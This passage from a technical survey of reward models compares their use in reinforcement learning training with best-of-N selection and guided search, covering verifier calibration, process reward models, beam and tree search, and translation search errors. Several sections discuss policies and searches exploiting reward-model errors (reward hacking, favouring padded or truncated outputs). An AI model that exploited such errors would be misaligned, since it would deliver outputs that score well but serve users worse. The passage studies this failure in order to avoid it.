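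Normalization enlarges errors along with real differences. If the scores in the example carry random errors of about 0.01, the errors are as large as the gaps between neighboring outputs, and dividing by the standard deviation makes both affect the policy strongly. If a prompt's outputs were all equally good, errors alone would produce large updates. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold in practice for GRPO, so normalization may not remove the problem entirely.

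Their proofs contain an example of the opposite case, a reward model that works well for training but poorly for selection. It ranks nearly all pairs of outputs wrongly but gives one excellent output a far higher score than any other. In a made-up example, the policy writes the excellent output once in 1,000 attempts. The reward model scores it 1 and gives all other outputs scores very close to 0, in reverse order of quality. Only the excellent output has a substantial advantage, so training with exact gradients makes it steadily more likely. With best-of-16, the samples include that output for only 1.6% of prompts. For the other prompts, the reward model picks the worst of the 16 samples.

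Normalizing within groups of 16 would remove this benefit of training. In the 98.4% of groups without the excellent output, the tiny reversed differences would become full-sized advantages and push the policy toward bad outputs. The example is extreme, but it shows that a score's usefulness for training depends on the algorithm as well as the reward model.

### Two verifiers that selected equally well

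Training also uses the scores of outputs that would never be selected. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this with software engineering agents, language models that try to fix reported problems in a codebase over many steps. The verifiers read the record of a whole attempt and estimate the probability that it succeeded. Using verifier A to choose among attempts raised the share of problems solved by 4.7 percentage points, and using verifier B raised it by 4.5. When the verifiers supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, A produced steady improvement, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

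To explain the difference, Shum and colleagues measured two properties that selection results don't reveal. One is the AUC, short for area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one:

AUC = P(score of a successful attempt > score of a failed attempt)

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

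The other property is the expected calibration error, which measures how far the scores are from actual success rates. Shum and colleagues sorted attempts into ten bins by score and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of attempts in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average score in the bin|

For example, suppose 60 of 100 attempts score 0.9 and 45 of them succeed, while the other 40 score 0.2 and 4 of them succeed. The success rates are 0.75 and 0.10, which differ from the scores by 0.15 and 0.10. Weighting these gaps by each group's share of the attempts gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. B's calibration error was about three times A's.

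An invented example with four attempts at one problem shows why a low AUC can damage training without affecting selection.

| Attempt | Score from a good verifier | Advantage | Score from a poor verifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.275 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.1 | −0.525 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.8 | 0.175 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.7 | 0.075 |

Both verifiers give their highest score to a correct attempt, so best-of-4 solves the problem either way. The good verifier has an AUC of 1 on these attempts, and the poor one has an AUC of 0.5. A training step with the poor verifier makes both wrong attempts more likely and one correct attempt much less likely. The next batch then comes from a policy that makes those mistakes more often. Selection leaves the policy unchanged, so its errors don't compound.

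### How much calibration matters

The case for calibration is weaker than the case for separating correct attempts from incorrect ones. A verifier that scores every attempt 0.5, when half of them succeed, has a calibration error of zero but produces no useful gradient. So Shum and colleagues can't be right in general when they argue that a calibrated score gives, on average, the same policy update as the true result would.

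The training algorithm normalizes rewards within each group of answers to the same problem. If the verifier's score is the only reward, halving every score makes calibration worse but doesn't change the update. In this setup, calibration error can harm training only if it changes the relative gaps between scores within a group.

A large calibration error can have little effect on selection. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on equal amounts of data with different proportions of successful and failed attempts, then used them to choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a coding model that solved 67.0% of the problems in one try. With two successes for every failure in the training data, the calibration error was 0.121 and the selected attempts solved 71.0% of the problems. With one success for every eight failures, the calibration error rose to 0.541, but the selected attempts still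 solved 70.6%. A verifier trained mostly on failures tends to give everything low scores, but this hardly affects selection if the attempts stay in a similar order. The AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738.

The comparison of A and B doesn't isolate either property as the cause of the collapse. B learned from a different mix of successes and failures than A. B's examples all came from one data source and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, while A's came from several sources and included attempts by Qwen models. The policy in the reinforcement learning experiments was also a Qwen model, so the collapse may partly reflect the same kind of mismatch between reward model and policy that Malik and colleagues found.

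### Combining a verifier with tests

Shum and colleagues got their best training results by adding the verifier's score to the outcome of running the code against tests:

- If the attempt passes the tests, the reward is 1 + score.
- If the agent doesn't finish, the reward is −0.5 + score.
- If it finishes but fails the tests, the reward is just the score.

Because the score lies between 0 and 1, a passing attempt always gets at least 1 and a failing one at most 1, so the verifier can't put a failure above a success. It can only separate attempts with the same test result, which a reward of 0 or 1 can't do. The scale of the score matters here, unlike in selection, because it determines how much the verifier's score counts relative to the tests.

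The policy trained with this hybrid reward solved 54.8% of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt at each, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained with tests alone. A policy trained with only the verifier's score improved faster at first but did less well later. The researchers also tried a poorly calibrated verifier that selected about as well but had a lower AUC. The table shows percentage scores on four other benchmarks.

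| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and verifier | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Verifier only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated verifier did badly on all four. It was a third model with only 5,000 training examples, so calibration is again just one of several differences. Still, a developer who chose between these verifiers by their selection results could have ended up with a much worse policy.

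The same research shows that selection can fail when a verifier is trained on too little data. With more than 20,000 training examples, the share of problems solved generally rose as the number of candidates increased to 32, but with fewer than 5,000 it could fall. Shum and colleagues think a larger set of candidates is more likely to include an unfamiliar kind of attempt, and one undeserved high score is enough to decide the result. A developer who tested an undertrained verifier with only a few candidates might see an improvement that disappears with more.

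### Process reward models

In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek-AI found that process reward models were good at reranking a model's answers but did not help enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the computation they required. It also warned of reward hacking and noted that retraining the reward model to keep up would take more resources and complicate the process.

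Both objections are stronger for training than for selection. A fixed policy doesn't adapt to the reward model's mistakes, so the reward model's accuracy on its outputs will stay about the same if the prompts are similar. Training keeps changing the policy toward whatever scores higher, so the reward model has to score steps unlike those it was trained on.

Later evidence supports DeepSeek's view of reranking. Several of the reward models Kim and colleagues tested were process reward models, and one of these was the best at choosing among 64 solutions. The researchers combined its step scores by taking their geometric mean. On training, Shum and colleagues found that their learned verifier did about as well alone as tests did, and that using both did better than tests alone. This is evidence against any general rule that a learned scorer isn't worth using in reinforcement learning. But their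 verifier judges whole attempts, so the results don't address DeepSeek's objections to scoring each step.

### Testing for the intended use

The outputs used to test a reward model affect whether the test predicts its performance in training or in best-of-N selection. Of the five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained, the one that had seen no outputs from the policy had the highest accuracy on a standard dataset, 76%, and the lowest on the policy's own outputs, 59%. Reward models with this pattern were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. The relevant data for training are the training prompts and the policy's outputs, which change as it learns, while the relevant prompts for best-of-N are the ones users send.

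A test also has to make the reward model judge quality rather than some easier cue. Kim and colleagues found that existing benchmarks predicted both best-of-N and PPO results only weakly, partly because of how those benchmarks pair answers. In a common design for mathematics, people write the correct solutions and a language model writes the wrong ones. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by preferring shorter solutions. Results on this design explained at most 3% of the variation in overoptimization between reward models. A design that compared three correct with three incorrect solutions, all drawn at random from various models, explained 84% to 94%.

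A test that predicts overoptimization under selection well isn't necessarily the best test for training. One benchmark design had an r² close to 0.9 with that overoptimization but 0.74 with PPO results, while another had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to treat the degree of overoptimization as a useful tool, not as the goal.

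## Steering a search with scores for unfinished outputs

Best-of-N discards most of the text it generates, because the policy finishes every candidate before the reward model scores any of them. Guided decoding scores outputs while the policy is still writing them and uses the remaining compute on the most promising ones. To do this well, a search has to rank fragments with a value function, which gives the expected final reward if a specified policy completes the fragment. A reward model fitted to finished outputs has learned to score complete answers, but it hasn't been trained to predict how good an answer a fragment will become.

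### The optimal rule for the next piece

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives each complete output y a weight of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). The probability that an output begins with a fragment s is proportional to the total weight of all outputs that begin with s. Dividing the total for s followed by a piece z by the total for s alone gives the probability of writing z next:

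π*(z | x, s) = π_ref(z | x, s) · e^(V(s, z)/β) / e^(V(s)/β)

V(s) = β · log E_ref[e^(r(x, y)/β) | y begins with s]

The rule multiplies the reference policy's probability for each possible next piece by the exponential of the scaled value of the resulting fragment, then rescales the results to sum to one. A piece can be a token, which is a word or part of a word, or a whole step of reasoning. If β is large, the value V is close to the ordinary value function, which is the average reward when the reference policy completes the fragment. As β approaches zero, V approaches the reward of the best completion the reference policy could write.

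In this invented example, the policy answers in two steps. It starts with A, B or C, each with probability 1/3, and each start has two equally likely endings. The reward model scores all six finished answers correctly.

| First step | Rewards of the two endings | Reward model's score for the first step alone | Average reward | V at β = 1 | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.4 | 4 |
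| B | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | 5, −1 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 5 |

A search that keeps the highest-scoring first step chooses B, perhaps because B already looks like an answer, and always ends with a reward of 1. Best-of-4 on finished answers, with the same reward model, finds the answer with a reward of 5 about 52% of the time.

A search can discard the best completion even when its value function is correct. First step A has the highest average reward, so it is the right choice if the policy will finish the answer unaided. If the search can also choose between the endings, C is better. The optimal rule at β = 1 starts with C 69% of the time, A 29% and B 3%. The value of an unfinished output therefore depends on how the rest of it will be written.

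### Scoring every token with a full-output reward model

The simplest form of guided decoding ignores this problem. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied an ordinary reward model to every fragment. At each position, their method takes the k tokens that the language model considers most likely and gives each token v a combined score:

score(v) = LM(v | context) + w · r(context followed by v)

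LM is the language model's score for the token, and w sets the strength of the guidance. The method then appends the highest-scoring token, or samples one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. This has the same form as the optimal rule, with w in place of 1/β and the reward model's score for the fragment in place of V.

The method was tested on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a reward model trained on comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than when the model always wrote the most likely next token. GPT-4 rated the guided replies at least as good as the unguided ones on 64% of 300 prompts.

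As Khanov and colleagues increased w, the strength of the guidance, the average reward rose and then fell. The same reward model guided the replies and judged them once finished, so this was not ordinary overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising. In best-of-N, a larger N can't lower the average proxy reward. The researchers suspect that a high w favors short-term rewards, as one would expect if a fragment's score predicts the final score poorly.

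*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can minimize the usual Bradley-Terry training loss while giving unfinished outputs any scores at all, because the loss depends only on the scores of complete outputs. In the paper's example, a reward model gives every unfinished output 0 and every complete output its proper score. This model minimizes the loss, but using it to guide decoding affects only the last token, and the unguided policy chooses all the others.

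The proof shows only what training permits. In practice, a network that scores a complete answer highly will probably also give a high score to the same answer without its last sentence. Experiments are needed to determine how far that similarity extends toward the start of an answer, but the gains of the token-scoring method suggest that fragment scores carry some information.

### Learning what a fragment is worth

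Developers can instead train a model on fragments. Rashid and colleagues cut both outputs in each comparison to the same length and labeled the fragment from the preferred output as preferred. They did this at many lengths and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the resulting pairs. The label is often wrong for a single pair, since a bad answer can start well. But with enough data, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that the output continuing the first will beat the output continuing the second. The completions come from whoever wrote the preference data, so the score is a kind of value function for those writers, not for the policy that the search is steering.

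Controlled decoding, a method by Mudgal and colleagues (2024), addresses that mismatch. It has the policy complete fragments, scores the completions with a full-output reward model, and trains a value function to predict the scores. Rashid and colleagues point out that developers must repeat this training for every new policy. They tested a variant named after FUDGE, an earlier method that also guides generation token by token. (PPO's value model estimates a similar quantity for the policy in training.)

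The table shows their results for GPT2-large summarizing Reddit posts and Zephyr-7B responding to UltraFeedback, a broader set of instructions. Each figure is an average reward over 100 samples, computed with a full-output reward model different from the one trained on fragments.

| Method | Summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
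| Full-output reward model on fragments | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| Reward model trained on fragments | 2.36 ± 0.20 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 ± 0.19 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |

Training on fragments helped, as the theory predicts. But controlled decoding did worse on summaries than the method with no proper value function, so a sounder target doesn't guarantee a better result. (It was a baseline in a test of a competing method, and its developers might have tuned it better.)

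Best-of-10 did about as well as the best guided method on summaries and much better on UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 also chose best-of-10 answers over those from the fragment-trained guided method more often, by 52% to 29%. The main argument for guidance was that it took less computation. Best-of-10 adds nine times the computation of a single answer. Guidance that scored ten tokens at each position added 4.3 times when the reward model was a little under half the size of the policy, and 0.47 times when it was about a twentieth of the size.

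*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a fragment by its best possible completion, as in the last column of the example. It adds a training constraint that requires a fragment's score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. This target suits a search that will keep choosing well, but it is the most vulnerable to errors, because a single overrated completion can raise the score of every fragment that leads to it. The best completion may also be one that the policy would almost never write.

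### Process reward models and whose completions they predict

In mathematics, developers usually guide a search with a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. Its scores predict different things depending on the training labels. If people marked each step as correct or incorrect, the score predicts whether the step is correct, so a true but useless step should score high. If the labels come from rollouts, in which a policy completes the solution from that step several times, the score predicts how often this policy succeeds from there. The same step should then score low if the policy tends to fail after it.

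Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tried both human and automatic labels. They first trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public set of human judgments on steps that GPT-4 had written. Even best-of-N easily exploited this reward model when the solutions came from Google's PaLM 2, probably because PaLM 2 writes differently from GPT-4. They then sampled 16 PaLM 2 solutions to each question, had PaLM 2 continue from every step 16 times, and labeled each step with the fraction of continuations that reached the correct final answer.

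These labels describe one policy. Snell and colleagues applied the model trained on them to a version of PaLM 2 that they had fine-tuned to revise its own answers. They found that this model worked less well than a verifier trained on the fine-tuned version's outputs. A developer who updates the policy may therefore need new labels, even if the questions and the standard of correctness stay the same.

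The labels are also coarse where search matters most. If the policy succeeds from a step 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that all 16 rollouts will fail, and in that case the step gets the same label as a hopeless one. If the true success rate is 50%, the label has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

Some developers train a reward model both to score the steps so far and to estimate the probability of later success. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, called BiRM.

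### Combining step scores

To compare finished solutions, a developer has to turn each solution's step scores into one number. Three common rules are to use the product of the scores, the lowest score, or the last score. In this invented example, each rule picks a different solution.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and steady | 0.95 at each of 8 steps | 0.66 | **0.95** | 0.95 |
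| Short | 0.85, 0.85 | **0.72** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Uneven | 0.90, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.40 | **0.99** |

The right rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The uneven solution then probably contains a mistake at its second step, even if the third looks good. If each score is the policy's chance of reaching the right answer from that point, the last score already takes the earlier steps into account. The 0.40 then means only that the solution was in doubt at that stage. Multiplying the scores would count the same risk several times and favor short solutions for no good reason.

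Snell and colleagues got their best results by rating each solution by the score of its last step, while earlier researchers had preferred the lowest step score. They attribute the difference to their rollout labels. Using only the last score makes a process reward model function like an outcome reward model. It still selected better solutions than an outcome reward model trained from the same base, by a margin that grew with the number of samples. Snell and colleagues suggest that learning to score every step may mainly improve the model's internal representation of solutions.

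### Beam search, lookahead and tree search

Beam search develops several fragments in parallel. With a budget of 16 and four continuations per fragment, it works as follows:

1. Sample 16 first steps from the policy.
2. Score them and keep the best 4.
3. Sample 4 next steps from each, which gives 16 longer fragments.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until the solutions are complete, then choose among them.

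This search generates about as much text as best-of-16, but it uses the scores to select at every step, and the effects of those selections add up. The final solutions are also less varied. They contain at most four of the 16 original first steps, and only one if the four best fragments at the next stage all begin with the same step.

Before scoring a fragment, lookahead search has the policy write up to k more steps, always taking the most likely token. The score at the end of that continuation becomes the fragment's score. It should be more accurate because less of the solution remains to be written, but the search generates k + 1 times as much text.

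Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of all the fragments it has tried, so it can return to one that it passed over earlier. A common rule for choosing which continuation a of fragment s to explore next is to take the one with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln n(s) / n(s, a))

Q is the estimated value of the continuation, n(s) is the number of visits to the fragment, and n(s, a) is the number of visits to that continuation. The second term is large for continuations the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. After each visit, the search completes the solution and uses the result to update the estimates along the path. A low initial score delays a good fragment but doesn't necessarily eliminate it, whereas beam search would discard it.

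### Small and large budgets

Snell and colleagues compared best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search on 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst of the three for the same amount of computation.

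The averages combine easy and hard problems, on which the methods performed differently. The researchers sorted the problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them unaided in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

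They attribute the decline to the search exploiting the process reward model. On easy problems the reward model's scores are mostly accurate, so a stronger search has little to gain and mainly amplifies features the reward model overrates. Some solutions the search found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems the policy seldom writes a correct solution by chance, so the benefit of guidance toward one outweighs the harm from the reward model's errors.

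This account is less convincing for lookahead search, because Snell and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate two possible causes of its results. They cite the results as evidence that the most powerful search exploits the scores most, but they also blame the extra computation that lookahead requires. A three-step lookahead uses four times the computation per fragment, so with the same total computation it has a quarter as many fragments to choose from.

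Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty performed almost as well as best-of-N while using a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. The process reward model's average score was nearly as good a guide to difficulty as the true success rate. But estimating difficulty took 2,048 samples per problem, which the comparison left out, so realizing the saving would require estimating difficulty with much less computation.

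Search doesn't always lose its advantage as the budget grows. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used process reward models built from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Monte Carlo tree search was more accurate than best-of-N, beam search and majority voting when computation was plentiful, but best-of-N did better when time was short. Snell and colleagues' lookahead search, which they treated as largely representative of tree search, left out the exploration term that lets a search recover from a bad score. Chen and colleagues also filtered their training labels, keeping only steps for which several language models agreed on where the error was. Either difference could explain why their result was different.

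### Discarding the only correct paths

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for the point at which a search goes wrong. They compared beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter policies and two kinds of verifier: a process reward model and an outcome value model, which learns to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

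The table shows how many percentage points beam search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling on MATH, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the policy. Level 5 is the hardest, and the researchers left it out of the training data for the last two columns.

| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, unseen | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
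| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

Search helped everywhere with one finished solution but hurt everywhere with 32, and the harm was mostly larger on harder problems and on levels missing from the training data. The comparison also favored search, because search sampled eight continuations for every fragment it kept and so generated roughly eight times as much text.

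Coverage also favors repeated sampling because it assumes that someone can recognize a correct solution among the 32, as a proof checker can. A user normally receives one answer, so repeated sampling could still do worse than search if that answer is chosen poorly. The results show that search eliminates correct solutions, but not that best-of-32 would return better answers. The difference in measures may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Snell and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of the chosen answer and found search most useful on fairly hard problems. With only one finished solution, coverage and accuracy are the same, and Yu and colleagues also found the largest gains at Levels 2 to 4.

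To locate the failures, they had the policy complete each fragment several times, 16 times for MATH problems, and called a fragment valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by the outcome value model, depending on the policy and the problems, the policy had written valid fragments at some step and the search discarded them all. These figures may overstate how often the value model was at fault, because a fragment with one success in 16 counts as valid and one with none doesn't, though their true chances of leading to the right answer may be almost equal.

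A separate test covered only the first step. As the number of candidate first steps rose to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifier's success in picking one barely improved and sometimes fell.

Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the outcome value model's score for a fragment with its score for one random completion of that fragment. This raised the success rate of the selection steps by 1.7 percentage points on MATH and by 6.0 on the unseen Level 4 problems. Mixing the two scores did less well than using the completion's score alone. A single random completion gives a very noisy estimate of a fragment's value, so the model's direct scores for fragments must have been poor. But completing every fragment takes far more computation, and the results weren't adjusted for that.

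They didn't test larger verifiers or more training data, and they suspect that noisy labels in the public dataset made their process reward model worse. The size of the losses is therefore specific to these models.

### When a better search gives a worse translation

Machine translation gave an earlier and more extreme warning. A neural translation model assigns a probability to each next word, and the probability of a translation is the product of these. Translation systems normally use beam search to look for a highly probable translation, but it can miss the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds it. Every added word lowers the product, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found.

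They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU, a standard measure, scores a translation by its overlap with a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search keeping 10 fragments | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

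For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This can happen because each additional word lowers a translation's probability. If each word of a good 40-word translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00013. An empty output is more probable than that even if the model gives stopping immediately a probability of only 0.001. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the empty translation was almost always the most probable. The problem was smaller in a larger, more carefully optimized model, but 26% of its most probable translations were still empty.

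Ordinary beam search works because it rarely searches far enough to find these outputs. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that translation quality peaks when the beam keeps 10 fragments and declines with wider beams as translations become too short. The very short solutions in the mathematics searches look like a milder case of the same failure.

Correcting for length helped but didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable translations barely exceeded that minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the length restored normal lengths. It also raised exact search's BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4 on the roughly half of the sentences for which exact search remained feasible. Ordinary beam search without the correction scored 37.0. In a later example from *Digging Errors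 in NMT* (2021), the empty translation again ranked first, and the best of the ten most probable translations ranked last.

This case resembles search with a reward model in how the score is used, although no reward model was involved and probabilities have a bias toward short outputs that a learned reward may not share. Training made the model good at predicting the next word of human translations, but nothing in training required the most probable complete output to be good. A developer who tested only with beam search would have had no reason to suspect the fault.

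### Choosing a robot's next action

Guided selection also works outside text. *RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to control robot arms. A fixed policy takes camera images and an instruction and proposes several movements. A small process reward model scores them and predicts the direction in which each could improve. The system generates further candidates in that direction, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The process then repeats from the robot's new position. Unlike a text search, the robot can't go back and try another branch.

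The scores estimate how close a movement is to an expert's, not how likely it is to succeed. To train the reward model, Dai and colleagues took movements from expert demonstrations, added random noise, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to give a higher score to whichever variant was closer to the expert's movement. This requires no rollouts or new labels, but it treats the expert's movement as the only good one. If the expert passed an obstacle on the left and the policy is passing it safely on the right, a movement toward the obstacle may score higher than one that stays clear of it.

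The method was tested in CALVIN, a simulation in which a robot receives five instructions in a row. The training data came from three environments, and the tests took place in a fourth.

| Policy | Average instructions completed in a row, policy alone | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| Dita | 3.61 | 3.84 |
| MoDE | 4.01 | 4.12 |

One reward model improved all three policies without retraining, which suggests that closeness to an expert depends less on the policy than a value learned from rollouts does. The gains are modest, and they might be smaller for a developer who had to fix the number of candidates in advance, because the results with selection are the best the researchers achieved with each policy.

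On a real robot, the average success rate rose from 72.9% to 88.6%, or from 51 to 62 successes in 70 trials (ten for each of seven conditions). Most of the improvement came from tasks with objects in unfamiliar positions. For stacking bowls, the success rate in such positions rose from 40% to 70%.

The problem of scoring fragments also appears in the results for MoDE, which plans several movements at once. The reward model scores only the first movement of each plan, but the robot carries out the whole plan. More candidates usually helped, but the gains were irregular, which Dai and colleagues attribute to this mismatch. A plan can begin with a movement close to the expert's and still continue badly.

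## Selecting with the reward model the policy was trained on

A developer who has trained a policy against a reward model can conveniently reuse that model to choose among the policy's outputs. Training has already improved the policy using the model's scores, and selecting by them again mostly continues that process. This helps where training stopped too early, but it can do harm where training had already gone far enough.

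### Applying the same score twice

Under the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the trained policy's probability for an output is

π_train(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the developer then uses the softened version of best-of-N, which draws one of the policy's samples with probability proportional to e^(s·r). If there are many samples, the output that reaches the user follows

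π_train(y | x) · e^(s·r(x, y)) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^((1/β + s)·r(x, y))

Training with a smaller penalty and no selection would have produced the same distribution. With β = 0.5 and s = 2, the result is the policy that training with β = 0.25 would have produced.

Ordinary best-of-N leads to the same conclusion, because it multiplies an output's probability by a factor that depends only on how its score ranks. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz et al., 2024) approximates this factor by an exponential of the output's win rate, with a coefficient that grows with N. In both versions of best-of-N, neither training nor selection changes the relative probability of two outputs with equal scores, even if one is excellent and the other is a fluent mistake.

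The simplest case is a policy trained to imitate best-of-N. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this method, by Sessa and colleagues. If the policy imitates best-of-4 perfectly, picking the best of 16 of its outputs by the same score is equivalent to picking the best of 64 from the original policy, because each of the 16 is already the best of 4. The developer saves computation but learns no more about the outputs than a larger N would have shown.

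Training a policy on a reward model and then selecting outputs with the same model can move the output distribution further from the reference policy than the two steps' separate effects would add up to. Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.5 raises the mean score to 2 and gives the policy a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference. Best-of-16 sampling from the trained policy raises the mean score by another 1.77. Best-of-16 alone would move a policy 1.84 nats, but the combined divergence from the reference is 7.4 nats because both steps favor outputs that the same reward model scores highly. Best-of-N sampling from the reference policy would need an N of about 7,000 to reach the same mean score.

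Real training falls short of the exact solution. The policy shares one set of weights across all prompts, so it may still produce low-scoring outputs for some prompts even when its average score is high. Selection can remove those outputs, which is the main reason to expect any benefit from reusing the same reward model.

### When the second push does harm

In an invented example, a policy answers 20% of questions correctly. The reward model scores correct answers 2 points higher than wrong ones on average, and each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The error comes from something users dislike, such as padding, and each undeserved point reduces an answer's value to them by a tenth of the value of a correct answer. The table shows the effect of the total strength, 1/β + s. The effect is the same however the developer divides that total between training and selection.

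| Total strength | Correct answers | Share of the score's variance due to correctness | Average undeserved score | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 39% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 65% | 48% | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 93% | 20% | 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 99% | 4% | 3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.5% | 4 | 0.60 |

Selection with s = 2 on the untrained policy raises the value from 0.20 to 0.73. The same selection on a policy already trained with β = 0.5 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.60. The reward model is no less accurate in the second case, but nearly every candidate is now correct, so the differences between their scores come mostly from padding. Selection therefore favors padded outputs, which lowers the value because users dislike padding.

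The example optimistically assumes that the reward model's error has the same distribution before and after training. In practice, the errors may grow as training moves the policy away from the outputs that the reward model learned from.

### Selection, training and both in WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues compared the two uses on their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, starting from a baseline fine-tuned on human demonstrations. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the baseline's 68% of the time, and the answers of the policy trained with reinforcement learning to the baseline's 58% of the time. Those preferences are leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the leads had added up, people would have preferred answers that combined both methods to the baseline's about 75% of the time. But the combination offered little benefit over selection alone, so they used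 only selection in their main evaluation.

They suggest several reasons why selection did better:

- It uses more computation per question.
- Web browsing is unpredictable, so 64 attempts can visit many more sites, and the reward model judges what they found with hindsight.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and selection doesn't.
- The reward model's comparisons came mainly from the baseline and from best-of-N policies, which may have made it more robust to selection than to training.

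They give two reasons why combining reinforcement learning with selection failed. Both methods optimize against the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, especially with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes the policy's outputs less varied, which leaves less to select from.

The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, which have different remedies. The developer should collect new comparisons of the trained policy's outputs if the old comparisons were the problem, or change the training if the loss of variety was. The 58% figure also depends on the baseline. Nakano and colleagues originally saw a larger gap between the baseline and reinforcement learning, and closed much of it by tuning the baseline's sampling temperature and number of training passes.

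### Learned rewards that fail a new policy

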